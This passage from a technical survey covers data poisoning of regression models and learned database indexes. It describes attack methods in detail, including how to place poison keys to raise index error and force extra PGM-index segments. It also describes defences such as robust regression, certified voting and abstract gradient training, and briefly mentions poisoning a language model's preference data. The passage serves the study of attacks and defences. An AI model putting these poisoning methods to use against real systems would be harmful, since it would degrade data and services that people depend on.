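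Filtering cannot separate the clean mountain records from the poisoned ones, because both have the same feature value and therefore much the same score. After standardisation, each mountain record lies about 32 standard deviations from the mean, and the 11 poisons raise the variance of the feature from 1 to about 2.1. The filter detects this excess variance, but if it removes all the mountain records, the model has no data on mountain sites.

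### A lower bound for every convex loss

Chen, Koehler and colleagues show that Huber regression can fail even when the attacker changes only the responses. The attacker can set each record's response with probability ε but cannot choose which records to corrupt. Their theorem covers every convex loss, including the Huber, absolute and squared losses.

Their counterexample has one feature x, which equals −R with probability ε/(10R) and 1 otherwise. The true slope is 0 and the noise has variance 1. The attacker changes responses only at x = 1, setting a share ε of them to R + 1.

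If ε = 10 per cent and R = 1,000, only one record in 100,000 has the rare value, and absolute loss gives a slope of about 0.126. The resulting error is 0.126 noise standard deviations at x = 1, which hardly matters, but 126 at the rare value. The clean records at the rare value do not fit this slope, and each counts 1,000 times as much as a common record, but there are too few of them to outweigh the corrupted responses. Huber regression with a small threshold behaves nearly the same way. Unrestricted least squares does much worse, with a slope of 9.1.

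In general, the clean squared error is at least ε³R/40 when R is at least 1/ε and the slope may range between −1 and 1. This lower bound grows without limit as R increases, whereas the best possible error does not depend on R. But with 10 per cent corruption, the bound exceeds ε² only when R is more than 400 times the noise. The result is therefore a warning about rare, extreme cases, such as the unusual robot-arm states that Chen, Koehler and colleagues mention, and has little bearing on a house-price model with all values between 0 and 1.

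Their own method alternates between least squares and choosing a weight for each record. It resembles TRIM, but the weights must preserve nearly all of the variation in the features in every direction. In the example, the rare records supply 10/11 of the sum of squared feature values, so the method has to keep at least 89 per cent of their weight. A wrong slope then produces huge residuals that it can't discard. With enough data, the method's error is about εσ√log(1/ε), whatever R is. When more than a third of the records are corrupted, the alternation can get stuck, and they switch to a slower algorithm that works up to almost one half.

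The constraint on the weights relies on the corrupted records being chosen at random. Chen, Koehler and colleagues show that if the attacker can choose the records or alter the features, an error of order εR² is unavoidable without further assumptions. Their method therefore offers no such guarantee against an attacker who adds poisons with features of their choice.

### Bayesian hard thresholding

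The indistinguishability limit applies to methods that use only the mixed data. Outside information can help a modeller tell clean records from poisoned ones. For example, if earlier studies suggest that mountain sites have slightly cleaner air, the modeller can reject a group of records that implies an enormous difference.

*Robust Bayesian Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Fan, Li and Hu, 2022) adds such prior knowledge to an older method, which repeatedly singles out the points with the largest residuals. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) showed that this older method can recover the exact weights even if the attacker sees all features before corrupting the responses, provided that the clean responses are noiseless, the features are well-behaved and only a limited share of the responses is corrupted.

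The first algorithm of Fan and colleagues, TRIP, works as follows:

1. Start with an estimated corruption of zero for every response.
2. Subtract the estimated corruptions from the responses and fit the weights, with a penalty for moving away from a prior guess w₀.
3. Compute the residuals of the original responses. Keep the k largest as the new corruption estimates and set the others to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, then fit ordinary least squares to the corrected responses.

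For a prior of relative strength ξ that is not too large, the analysis guarantees convergence if the assumed share of corrupted responses is at most about

0.3023 − √(0.0887 − 0.0040ξ).

Without a prior, this is just under half a per cent. With ξ = 1, which gives the prior about as much weight as the data when features are standard normal, it is about 1.1 per cent. Both are far below the 20 per cent used in the poisoning experiments. Fan and colleagues cite 23.9 per cent for absolute loss, but that method is consistent only if most clean responses have no noise.

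A wrong prior also causes an error proportional to the prior's distance from the true weights. If the prior's strength and the number of corrupted responses grow in proportion to the data, this part of the error bound does not shrink.

The second algorithm, BRHT, also varies each point's weight in the fit, so that badly fitting points count for less. This lets it rely less on the prior. Fan and colleagues report that it outperformed other methods against attackers who see the data. Their theory and threat model cover only corrupted responses, so the guarantee does not apply to an attacker who also chooses the features.

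### Poisoning with many weights

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studies training by gradient descent with a robust average of the gradients. One such average is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all gradients. With D weights, n clean points and p poisons, the attack can succeed when

D ≥ 169n²/p².

The attacker picks any target model, draws the poisons' features from the same distribution as the clean features, and gives each poison exactly the response that the target predicts, so the poisons' gradients are zero at the target. Each zero gradient can hold the geometric median at zero against a pull of up to 1, just as a point on a line can resist a pull of up to 1 under absolute loss. The clean gradients each pull with force 1, but in many dimensions their directions are so scattered that their combined pull is at most about 13n/√D. If the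 number of poisons, p, is larger than this, training that reaches the target stops there. The theorem does not show that training will reach the target from the usual starting point.

If poisons number 1 per cent of the clean points, the condition requires about 1.7 million weights. At a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, it requires 2,704, and the main theorem also needs about 134 million clean points. This result therefore can't explain why robust regression failed in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, where the datasets had only 88 to 274 features.

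Hoang suggests the problem might affect any reasonable way of averaging gradients, because an attacker can aim every poison in the same direction while clean points scatter. The theorem of Pensia and colleagues is evidence against this for normally distributed features. Their error bound allows a small constant share of poison and doesn't worsen with dimension if the number of data points grows in proportion. The results differ because the geometric median reduces each clean gradient to length 1, so little of it points in a useful direction, while Huber regression limits only the residual and keeps the full feature values. The filter also removes poisons that all point the same way. Hoang's experiments support the simpler precaution of training on fewer features.

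### Leverage or unrealistic assumptions?

Pensia and colleagues argue that the classical case against Huber regression assumes that the modeller includes every point, even those with grossly unusual features. In their view, the method fails only when nobody checks for these high-leverage points. They cite Huber's own textbook, where he writes that the statistician's task with sizable minority groups is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them".

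Chen, Koehler and colleagues object that such guarantees assume evenly spread clean data, which many applications don't have. Fan and colleagues similarly object that an earlier filtering method needs either the exact covariance of the clean features or many clean records without responses, which they say are often unavailable.

Who is right depends on the data. In the smoke example, satellites provide haze scores for the whole region, so the modeller can learn much about the features without trusting any sensor. This is only an approximation, because honest owners don't place their sensors at random. The house data are a much worse fit because they have many yes-or-no columns, and filtering the features would probably not have kept Huber regression from failing in the 2018 test.

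Another difficulty is the amount of data that fast algorithms need. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) considers normally distributed features with unknown covariance. Let κ be the ratio of the features' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. The paper's algorithm achieves an error of order σ√(εκ), provided εκ is below some constant, and needs about d/ε⁴ data points. For 275 features and 10 per cent poison, that is nearly 3 million points before constants and logarithms, compared with about 467 clean points in the house model.

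Slower methods avoid the dependence on κ but need about d²/ε² points, which is over 7 million here. Adil and colleagues also give evidence that the restriction on εκ is hard to avoid. Without it, a large class of efficient algorithms needs at least about min(dε²κ², d²ε²) points to do much better than a model that always predicts zero.

Protecting the features would help less than one might hope. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, let an attacker corrupt each response with probability ε after seeing its features, which stay clean. Huber regression and similar methods then have an error of about σε, up to a logarithmic factor, even with unlimited data. A better estimator exists, and it concentrates on points with extreme feature values, the ones that a filter would remove first. When the features are trustworthy, these points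 reveal the most about the slope. Its error does tend to zero, but only like

σε/√log(nε²/d).

With 10 per cent corruption and a million data points per feature, this is only a third of σε. The estimator must also search every direction in the feature space, and Diakonikolas and colleagues present strong evidence that no fast algorithm can match it.

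## 2020 to 2026: poison keys in learned indexes

A database index finds the record that belongs to a given key, such as a customer number. The usual index is a B+-tree, which narrows the search level by level through sorted keys. In 2018 Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed the learned index, in which a regression model predicts the record's position. The database then uses this model to look up the same keys it was fitted to. An attacker who adds a key therefore changes both the training data and the correct positions, a problem that Huber regression and RANSAC were not designed to solve.

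### How a line finds a record

The database stores its records in an array, sorted by key. In the simplest learned index, a line wx + b predicts the position of key x. If the record isn't there, a local search starts from the predicted position. Exponential search, for example, looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away until it has passed the key, then repeatedly halves the interval that must contain it. A bad prediction slows the lookup, but the search still finds the right record.

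Dividing a key's position by the number of keys gives the share of keys that are no larger than it. This share is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the keys, so researchers call the task CDF regression. One line can't fit the CDF of millions of irregular keys, so the recursive model index (RMI), an early design, uses a first model to send each query to one of many linear models, often thousands. Each linear model covers a short stretch of the list.

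Kornaropoulos and colleagues study an index that a database builds once from many people's data, such as records that patients contribute voluntarily. The attacker knows all the legitimate keys and adds poison keys before the database fits the model. The poisons must lie between the smallest and largest legitimate keys, because known defences would remove keys outside that range.

### The loss and the 2020 attack

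For N stored keys x with positions r from 1 to N, the lowest MSE that any line can achieve is

E = Var(r) − Cov(x, r)² / Var(x).

Kornaropoulos and colleagues' printed theorem swaps the two variances, but Sato and colleagues give the correct formula. Var(r) is always (N² − 1)/12, so the attacker can influence E only through the number of keys and their spacing.

With this formula, the attacker can compute E for each unused integer in the range and insert the integer that gives the highest E, instead of using the gradient methods used against ordinary regression. Checking every integer would be slow when the gaps between keys contain billions of them, but Kornaropoulos and colleagues found two shortcuts. Moving from one candidate to the next changes the averages in the formula by a known amount, so each new value of E takes constant time to compute. In all their experiments, the loss was also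 convex within each gap between neighbouring keys, so the attacker has to check only the two ends of each gap. To add several poisons, the attacker repeats this search, treating earlier poisons as ordinary keys.

In the earlier example with seven keys, the best line is 0.151x + 0.730 before the attack and 0.176x + 0.891 after the attacker inserts one key, 12.

| Key | Position before | Position after | Residual before | Residual after |
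|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | −0.39 | −0.83 |
| 12 (poison) | – | 3 | – | −0.004 |
| 13 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 19 | 4 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 5 | 6 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| 36 | 6 | 7 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| 39 | 7 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The formula gives an MSE of 4 − 3.872 = 0.128 before the attack and 5.25 − 4.952 = 0.298 after it. The poison more than doubles the MSE, but its residual is the smallest in the table. The keys 11, 12 and 13 form a steep step, where the position rises by 2 while the line rises by only 0.35. The line passes through the middle of the step, so it is too high at 11 and too low at 13. A defence that trims the point with the largest residual would remove the legitimate key 11.

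The small residual is probably due to the poison's position. Sato and colleagues observed that the best poisons tend to lie either near the ends of the range or where the regression line crosses the sequence of legitimate points. A poison at such a crossing has a small residual because the line already passes close to it.

### Why a robust fit doesn't undo the damage

Recovering the clean line, the usual aim of a defence, doesn't help an index, because the database also stores the poison key. On the eight stored keys, the clean line has an MSE of 0.868, almost three times that of the line fitted to the poisoned list. It predicts position 6.6 for key 39, whose record is now at position 8.

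Least squares gives the lowest possible MSE on the stored keys, so any other line, including one from Huber regression or RANSAC, has an MSE above 0.298. Leaving 12 out of the fit hardly changes the line, because the other keys keep their shifted positions.

Besides MSE, Kornaropoulos and colleagues report the average distance between the predicted and true positions. Absolute loss, the limit of Huber regression for a small threshold, minimises this distance. In the example, it lowers the average only from 0.457 to 0.453 positions, compared with 0.319 before the attack. The benefit could be larger on real data, where a robust fit might predict most keys more accurately but make large errors on a few.

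In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) repeat their earlier argument that robust regression can't deal with poisons beside legitimate keys, this time for a different type of index. Again, they don't test it. The argument from the stored keys seems stronger, because it would apply even if the poisons were easy to recognise.

### Why the best poisons touch legitimate keys

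Kornaropoulos and colleagues conjectured that the loss is convex within each gap. Sato and colleagues couldn't prove this, but they proved a weaker property that is enough to justify checking only the ends. Suppose the attacker slides a poison through a gap without passing another key. All positions stay the same, and only the poison's own value changes. The proof then has three steps:

1. The slope of E has the same sign as a simpler expression, g.
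2. The rate of change of g is a positive multiple of the covariance between the other keys and their positions. This covariance is positive because larger keys have higher positions.
3. So g always increases as the poison moves to the right. The loss can fall and then rise, but it can't rise and then fall, so its highest value in the gap is at one of the ends.

In the gap between 19 and 32, for example, a poison at 20 gives an MSE of 0.154 and one at 31 gives 0.204. A poison at 25 gives only 0.068, which is lower than before the attack, because it makes the keys more evenly spaced. The attacker needs to check only 11 of the 31 unused integers in the example.

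A similar argument shows that every poison in an optimal attack with several poisons must be adjacent to a legitimate key, either directly or through other poisons. If a run of consecutive poison keys touched no legitimate key, sliding the whole run left or right would increase the loss. With 50 legitimate keys in a range of about 1,000 integers, this restriction reduces the number of possible five-poison attacks from more than 6 trillion to at most 88 million, few enough for a computer to check them all.

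### Greedy attacks and better ones

A greedy attack adds poisons one at a time, choosing the best one at each step. Kornaropoulos and colleagues report that it matched an exhaustive search on every dataset they tried. Sato and colleagues found a counterexample in the same seven keys. The greedy attack first adds 12, which gives an MSE of 0.2984, slightly higher than the 0.2978 from adding 37. It then adds 10, which brings the MSE to 0.560, but the best pair, 37 and 38, gives 0.602.

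Across 3,000 small instances with 50 keys and up to five poisons, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93.3 per cent of the highest possible MSE. Sato and colleagues also propose an attack called Segment + Endpoint, which uses at most three runs of poisons: one beside the smallest key, one beside the largest, and one somewhere in between. The best attack of this form matched the optimum in all 3,000 instances. However, they also constructed a set of keys for which two separate poisons in the interior do more damage, so it isn't always optimal.

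With 1,000 keys, Segment + Endpoint produced an MSE up to about 1.16 times that of the greedy attack. Its exact version took more than 10,000 times as long to run as the greedy attack. A faster approximate version took about 20 times as long and came within 0.004 per cent of the exact result.

### An upper limit on the damage

When there are many poisons, checking every candidate attack is too slow, even with the adjacency rule. Sato and colleagues therefore calculate an MSE that no attack can exceed, by changing the problem in the attacker's favour in two ways.

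First, they allow poisons to have the same value as a legitimate key or as each other. The strongest attack then places every poison on a legitimate key. Second, they make the learner choose the slope before the attacker chooses the poisons, and let the learner adjust only the intercept afterwards. For a given positive slope, the strongest attack either puts all poisons on one key or divides them between the smallest and largest keys. This leaves roughly n + p cases to compare. The upper bound is the lowest worst-case MSE over all slopes.

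For one poison in the seven-key example, the bound is 0.311, and the best real attack reaches 0.298. In 6,000 trials with 1,000 keys, the greedy attack always reached at least 80 per cent of the bound, and 97 per cent on average. The two fastest ways of calculating the bound took at most 0.003 seconds.

### How much damage the attacks did

The poison percentages here are p/n, so 4, 10 and 20 per cent correspond to poisoning rates ε of 3.8, 9.1 and 16.7 per cent.

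When attacking a single regression line, Kornaropoulos and colleagues increased the MSE by a factor of up to 100 for uniformly distributed legitimate keys, but only up to 8 for normally distributed ones. This is largely because uniform keys lie almost on a line, so the clean MSE is tiny and even a modest increase is many times its size. Uniform keys are still relevant because each linear model in an RMI covers a short stretch of the list, where the spacing is often fairly even. After poisoning, a query had to search about 5 per cent of the dataset on average, ten times as much as before.

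To attack a whole RMI, they also had to decide how many poisons each linear model should receive. Their method starts with equal shares, then repeatedly swaps a poison for a legitimate key between neighbouring models, choosing the swap that increases the average loss most. A cap of two or three times the equal share keeps any model from receiving a suspicious number. On synthetic keys, the average loss rose by a factor of up to 300, and the loss of individual models by a factor of up to 3,000.

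The effect on real data was much smaller. Poisoning raised the RMI's loss by a factor of 4 to 24 on two datasets, 5,300 salaries of county employees in Miami and the latitudes of about 303,000 schools. Kornaropoulos and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the size of the synthetic dataset, which was four orders of magnitude larger. On the salary data, 10 per cent poison tripled the average distance between predicted and true positions. They could not measure lookup times because the optimised code for the original learned index was not public.

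Sato and colleagues did measure lookup times, using a single line fitted to 1,000 keys. Adding 4 per cent poison multiplied the MSE by up to 10, but even 20 per cent poison made lookups at most 1.6 times slower. Randomly chosen poison keys had almost no effect on lookup time.

The slowdown is much smaller than the increase in MSE because the index uses exponential search. A tenfold increase in MSE makes a typical error about three times as large. The search doubles its distance at each step, so it needs fewer than two extra doublings to cover the larger error, plus about as many extra steps to narrow the interval down again. A linear search, which checks every position in turn, would slow down in proportion to the error.

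### Would TRIM work on an index?

Kornaropoulos and colleagues raise two objections to TRIM, the defence that repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest residuals, but they did not test either objection.

Their first objection is that TRIM would be extremely inefficient, because every key's position depends on which other keys remain. The extra computation may be manageable, since one pass through the sorted list is enough to renumber the keys. More seriously, TRIM would no longer be guaranteed to stop. That guarantee depends on the current line's loss not rising when TRIM discards the points with the largest residuals. In the example, removing 11 from the poisoned list moves each of the six keys above it down one position. The current line's total squared error then rises from 2.39 to 5.56, even though there is one key fewer. Refitting lowers the error to 1.03, so TRIM might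 still work in practice, but it could also cycle between different selections.

The other objection is that the poisons cluster around legitimate keys, so TRIM can't remove them without also removing many legitimate ones. The example supports this, because the first key removed is 11, which is legitimate. An index can't discard a legitimate key, since users still need to find its record, but it could move the key to a separate structure. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* lists this as a possible direction for keys that look suspicious or are hard to fit.

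A separate structure would make mistakes less harmful, and the defence might not need to identify the poisons correctly. In the example, moving 11 out of the main list lowers the MSE from 0.298 to 0.147, close to the clean value of 0.128. The damage comes from three consecutive keys, and removing any one of them breaks up the run. This works less well with two poisons. When the attacker inserts 37 and 38, the largest residuals belong to 39 and 32, and moving those two keys lowers the MSE from 0.602 to 0.284, still more than twice the clean value. A test on real data would also have to include the time spent searching the second structure.

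### The 2026 attack on the PGM-index

The PGM-index covers the sorted list with as few line segments as possible while keeping every prediction within a preset number of positions of the correct one. An attacker can't push the error above this limit, but can force the index to use more segments and therefore more memory. The search engine Manticore Search and the database Infinity use structures of this kind, so the attack is relevant to software already in use.

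Sato and colleagues call their attack PGM-ATTACK. It works through the keys from left to right:

1. Find how many legitimate keys the current segment would cover without poison.
2. Try ten different numbers of poisons, from zero up to about twice the error limit, and place each group as a run of consecutive integers next to a legitimate key.
3. Choose the number that best balances a shorter segment against the poisons it uses up.
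4. Move on to the first legitimate key that the shortened segment no longer covers, and repeat.

A run of poisons raises the positions steeply over a very short distance. No single line can follow both this jump and the widely spaced keys after it, so the segment ends early. Making the run longer than about twice the error limit helps the attacker little, because the segment already covers only about one legitimate key.

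The tests used nine datasets of 200 million or 800 million keys. With an error limit of 128 positions and 10 per cent poison, the number of segments grew by a factor of 1.46 to 120. The largest increase was on YCSB, whose keys are so regular that 663 segments covered all 200 million, or about 300,000 keys each. After the attack, the index needed about 79,800 segments. The attacker inserted 20 million keys, which took 14.7 hours to compute.

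A 120-fold increase still leaves the index small, because it started out tiny. The poisoned index for YCSB takes up 1.2 megabytes, compared with 15.6 for a B+-tree on the same keys. The attack does more harm to the index's speed advantage over the B+-tree. Average lookup times for the PGM-index rose by up to 22 per cent, while those for the B+-tree hardly changed. On YCSB, the poisoned PGM-index took 0.79 microseconds per lookup and the B+-tree took 0.80.

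The same poison keys also affected other learned indexes. The RMI has a fixed number of models, so it used no more memory, but its lookups were up to 33 per cent slower. The attack assumes the attacker knows the error limit, although Sato and colleagues report that it remained substantially effective when the attacker guessed the limit wrong.

### Limits on insertions and other defences

In their earlier paper, Sato and colleagues say that counting the stored keys is unlikely to reveal an attack, because as little as 4 per cent poison can increase the MSE tenfold. They suggest that operators instead use the upper bound to work out how many new keys an index can accept before its MSE might exceed a tolerable limit. In the seven-key example, suppose the limit is three times the clean MSE. The index can safely accept one new key, because the bound of 0.311 is 2.4 times the clean MSE. It can't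 safely accept two, because adding keys 37 and 38 would raise the MSE to 4.7 times its clean value.

This method doesn't require the operator to recognise poisons, but it also counts legitimate insertions, so a busy database would reach the limit quickly and have to refit or split its models. The method covers only new keys within the existing range. The operator also has to trust the keys already in the index. In the attacks described here, the poisons arrive before the database builds the index, so the operator would calculate the bound from keys that include them.

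The PGM-index has a simpler guarantee that each new key adds at most one segment if the error limit is at least half a position. This holds because the operator can split the segment where the new key falls and raise the line on the right by one position, and one of the two parts will always have room for the new key. The guarantee is very loose, since it would allow 20 million extra segments on YCSB. A tighter bound that uses the actual keys allows at most 130,000 segments in total. If memory grows in proportion to the number of segments, that is about 2 megabytes, so an operator could reserve space for the worst case and still use far less than a B+-tree. As with the insertion limit, the calculation must start from clean keys.

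Sato and colleagues also consider inserting the most harmful keys in advance as dummy entries, so that an attacker cannot add them. They reject this because the index would grow by the full amount before any attack. They suggest allowing larger errors, or using more flexible models, in regions that are hard to fit. Kornaropoulos and colleagues warn that more complex models could cancel out the benefits of a learned index, whose linear models are fast and need only two or four stored numbers each. Where predictable performance matters more than memory, a database can keep its B+-tree, which grew by only about 10 per cent when the attacker added 10 per cent more keys.

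## 2022 onwards: certified predictions from many models trained on separate data

With the upper bound of Sato and colleagues, an operator can limit the damage to a learned index without identifying any poison keys. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) takes a similar approach to ordinary regression, calculating how many training points an attacker can add or delete without pushing a given prediction outside a chosen interval. This guarantee, called a certificate, needs no assumptions about how the clean data are distributed, unlike the recovery guarantees for fitted weights. It also covers individual predictions, whereas the theorem for TRIM covers only an average.

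### The median of 11 models

The basic method uses an odd number of models, T:

1. Split the training data into T parts that have no records in common.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Use the median of the T predictions as the final prediction.
4. Choose a lower and an upper limit for it. Count the models at or below the upper limit and the models at or above the lower limit, and let c be the smaller count.
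5. The final prediction stays within the limits if the attacker makes at most R = c − (T + 1)/2 changes to the training data.

Suppose 11 smoke models predict these readings for one place: 3.4, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.6 and 5.2. The median is the sixth, 4.0. Let the limits be 3.5 and 4.5. The median stays at or below 4.5 as long as six predictions do. Nine are, so the attacker can corrupt three models without pushing the median above 4.5. Ten predictions are at or above 3.5, so the attacker can corrupt four models without pushing the median below 3.5. The certificate is the smaller number, R = 3. An attacker who corrupts four models can raise the median to 4.6, and one who corrupts six can set it to any value. If all 11 predictions were within the limits, R would be 5, the most that 11 models can certify.

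Step 4 turns regression into a vote on whether the reading is at most 4.5. The median is at most 4.5 exactly when the majority of models vote yes. Hammoudeh and Lowd can therefore reuse certificates that others developed for classifiers. Their basic version builds on *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which certified at least half of the test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, it certified at least half against only nine added images.

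An average of the models would not give this protection. Using the median instead loses little accuracy. In 20 comparisons on clean data, the median was more accurate than the average in 11 and less accurate in five.

### Why one added point affects only one model

The split must not depend on the order of the records. If the first tenth of a list went to the first model, inserting one record would push others across the boundaries and change several models. Hammoudeh and Lowd assign each record to a part using a fixed function of its contents, so adding a record does not move any others. They also fix the random seeds, so that a model whose data has not changed makes the same predictions. They do not standardise the features with the mean and variance of the whole dataset, because one added point would then slightly change the input to every model.

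An attacker who knows the function that assigns records to parts can adjust a poison until it lands in a particular part. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which assumes that every poison corrupts a different model and that a single poison can make its model predict anything. The certificate depends only on how many models the poisons can reach, so it is the same whether a poison is in range, has a low residual or has extreme leverage. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered record may move to another part.

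The certificate counts records, but a smoke sensor sends a new reading every few minutes. If the function assigned each reading separately, one boxed sensor could soon affect all 11 models. A modeller could instead assign records by sensor, so that each sensor affects only one model however many readings it sends.

The certificate is also useful when the training data already contain poisons. If a defender computes R = 3 from poisoned data, no three changes, including removing three poisons, can move the prediction outside the limits. So if the attacker added at most three points, the clean data would also have given a prediction within the limits. The bounds for learned indexes lack this advantage because they require clean keys.

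### Certified nearest neighbours

The second method uses nearest-neighbour regression, which needs no separate models. It finds the k training points whose features are most similar to the new case's and combines their responses. Jia, Liu and colleagues pointed out that the classification version already takes a vote among the neighbours, in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020). Hammoudeh and Lowd predict the neighbours' median response and apply the same formula, with k in place of T.

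If the five neighbours have smoke readings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the upper limit is 5.2, four readings are below the limit and R is 4 − 3 = 1. Each added point can enter the neighbourhood and push out one neighbour, in the worst case one with a low reading. A variant uses all points within a fixed distance, so adding a point doesn't push any out. Its certificate is 2c − T − 1, where T is now the number of neighbours. In this example, that is 2 × 4 − 5 − 1 = 2.

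In the experiments, k was about half the size of the training set. A k this large makes the prediction very stable but uses little of the information in the features. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, each prediction used about 1,300 of the 2,600 houses as neighbours. Certifying a prediction against 104 changes, or 4 per cent of the data, requires at least 58 per cent of the neighbours' prices to be at or below the upper limit and at least 58 per cent to be at or above the lower one. The method achieved this for 30 per cent of the test houses. These must be houses with ordinary prices, close to the median of half the dataset.

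Hammoudeh and Lowd rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 for this method. They note that this implicitly confines added points to each feature's original range, so these certificates assume that poisons lie within it.

### Overlapping parts and models that survive one change

Training each model on a small part of the data makes it less accurate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, reuse each part in several classifiers, and Hammoudeh and Lowd adapt this to regression. Suppose they divide the data into 33 parts and give each part to three of 33 models. Each model trains on one eleventh of the data, as it would with 11 separate parts, but an added point reaches three models instead of one.

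If all 33 predictions are within the limits, the attacker has to corrupt 17 models. Six changes reach at most 18 models, so six might be enough, as with 11 separate models. But if no six parts together reach 17 different models, the attacker needs a seventh change. Finding the smallest set of parts that reaches 17 models is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Hammoudeh and Lowd run an optimisation program for up to 20 minutes, and a search that runs out of time can still provide a valid but smaller certificate.

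They also relax the assumption that one change ruins a model. If every model in the 11-model example can withstand one change, the attacker needs two changes for each of four models, and R rises from 3 to 7. To check whether a model can withstand a change, they retrain it once for every record in its part, leaving that record out. The check covers only deletions, and they knew of no efficient general method for insertions. On the Ames data split into 25 parts, the check increased training time from 63 seconds to 5,340 seconds.

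A check on deletions can still help against an attacker who only adds points, provided the defender runs it on the poisoned data, because removing the poisons then only requires deletions. The published tests used clean data, so they don't show how many predictions a defender could certify this way after an attack.

### Results on five datasets

The tests covered house prices in Ames and Austin, diamond prices, temperatures and life expectancy. A prediction counted as certified if it was close to the true value and would remain so after the stated number of changes. "Close" meant within 15 per cent for prices, 3 °C for temperatures and three years for life expectancy. The models were ridge regressions or XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The last four columns show percentages of test predictions. The first gives the accuracy of a single model with no certificate, and the other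 three give the percentage certified against any mix of insertions and deletions.

| Dataset | Training records | Records per model | Changes | Single model | Separate parts | Overlapping parts | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 2,600 | 21 | 20 (0.8%) | 90 | 45 | 52 | 51 |
| Austin | 12,000 | 40 | 40 (0.3%) | 71 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Diamonds | 48,000 | 96 | 150 (0.3%) | 74 | 51 | 48 | 15 |
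| Temperature | 308,000 | 205 | 600 (0.2%) | 86 | 54 | 55 | 23 |
| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 26 | 20 (0.8%) | 93 | 41 | 44 | 31 |

Each certificate covers every possible attack of the stated size, so all the certified predictions hold at once. No matter which 600 changes an attacker makes to the temperature data, at least about 55 per cent of the test predictions stay within 3 °C of the truth. The other predictions may also stay within that range, but they have no guarantee.

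Overlapping parts helped most on the small datasets. On Ames, with each model trained on one 25th of the data, they raised the share of predictions certified against eight changes from 57 to 70 per cent. They made little difference on the two largest datasets.

In the paper's main result, the best method certified half of the predictions on some datasets against changes to 1 per cent of the training data. That method combines overlapping parts with the check on deletions, so the result does not cover added poisons.

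### What the certificates cost

Splitting the data can reduce accuracy even without an attack. With 251 parts, each Ames model had about ten houses to learn from, and accuracy on clean data fell from 90 to 63 per cent. On the temperature data, 3,001 models with about 100 records each were as accurate as a single model trained on everything, and on the diamond data splitting improved accuracy slightly. The method therefore suits large datasets with relationships simple enough to learn from a small sample.

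The number of parts also limits how many poisons the defense can withstand. To withstand p poisons, the defender needs at least 2p + 1 models. For the 117 poisons in the 2018 test on house prices, that means 235 models, each trained on about two clean records, which is far too few for that regression. More generally, if a model needs s records to be useful, training on separate parts can certify predictions against changes to at most 1/(2s) of the data, or 0.5% when s = 100.

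A better voting scheme may not raise this limit much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions require s clean samples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/s poisons in a training set of N samples. If the conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The mountain sites supply one clean smoke record in 1,000, so the conjectured limit for 10,000 records is around ten poisons, the same number that creates a tie.

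Partitioning changes how the model fails on rare features, but it does not solve the problem. Of the 101 smoke models, at least 91 were trained without a mountain site. The models trained on the eleven poisons cannot outvote them, so the prediction for a mountain may be very stable. But that prediction uses little information about mountains, because most of the models treat the mountain like any other place.

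The defender also has to choose the tolerance. Certified accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the tolerance until it levelled off, so a wide interval can give high certified accuracy but may be of little practical use. The tests centred each interval on the true value, which is unknown for a new case. A defender would have to centre it on the prediction instead, and the certificate would then show that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

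### Certificates from 2023 to 2026

Most later work on voting concerns classification, and not all of it applies to regression. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves certificates by adding a second round between the two leading classes. This can't help regression, because a vote on whether the prediction exceeds a limit has only two options. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies to regression. It divides the features, rather than the records, among the models, which protects against a limited number of corrupted features.

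Some evidence suggests that voting works better in practice than the certificates guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports an attack that altered 10 per cent of a language model's preference data, almost certainly enough to reach all 20 voting models. For one target, the attack succeeded in 35.7 per cent of cases against a single model and 1.5 per cent against the vote. An attack designed to defeat the vote might do better, and regression may behave differently.

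Other researchers avoid splitting the data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) argues that voting can require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single model needs. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) develops the alternative, which follows one model through training and keeps, for each weight, an interval containing every value an attack could produce. At each step, the method bounds the gradient of every training point, uses the worst case for the points the attacker controls, and widens the intervals accordingly. If gradients always lie between −1 and 1, for example, replacing one point in a batch of 100 changes the average gradient by at most 0.02.

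This typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the intervals can become too wide to be useful. They widen at every training step. The method also chooses the worst points separately for each weight, although a real attacker must use the same points for all weights. Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get meaningful guarantees. They suggest combining their method with voting. This might provide an efficient way to show that each model can withstand an added point, which Hammoudeh and Lowd lacked.

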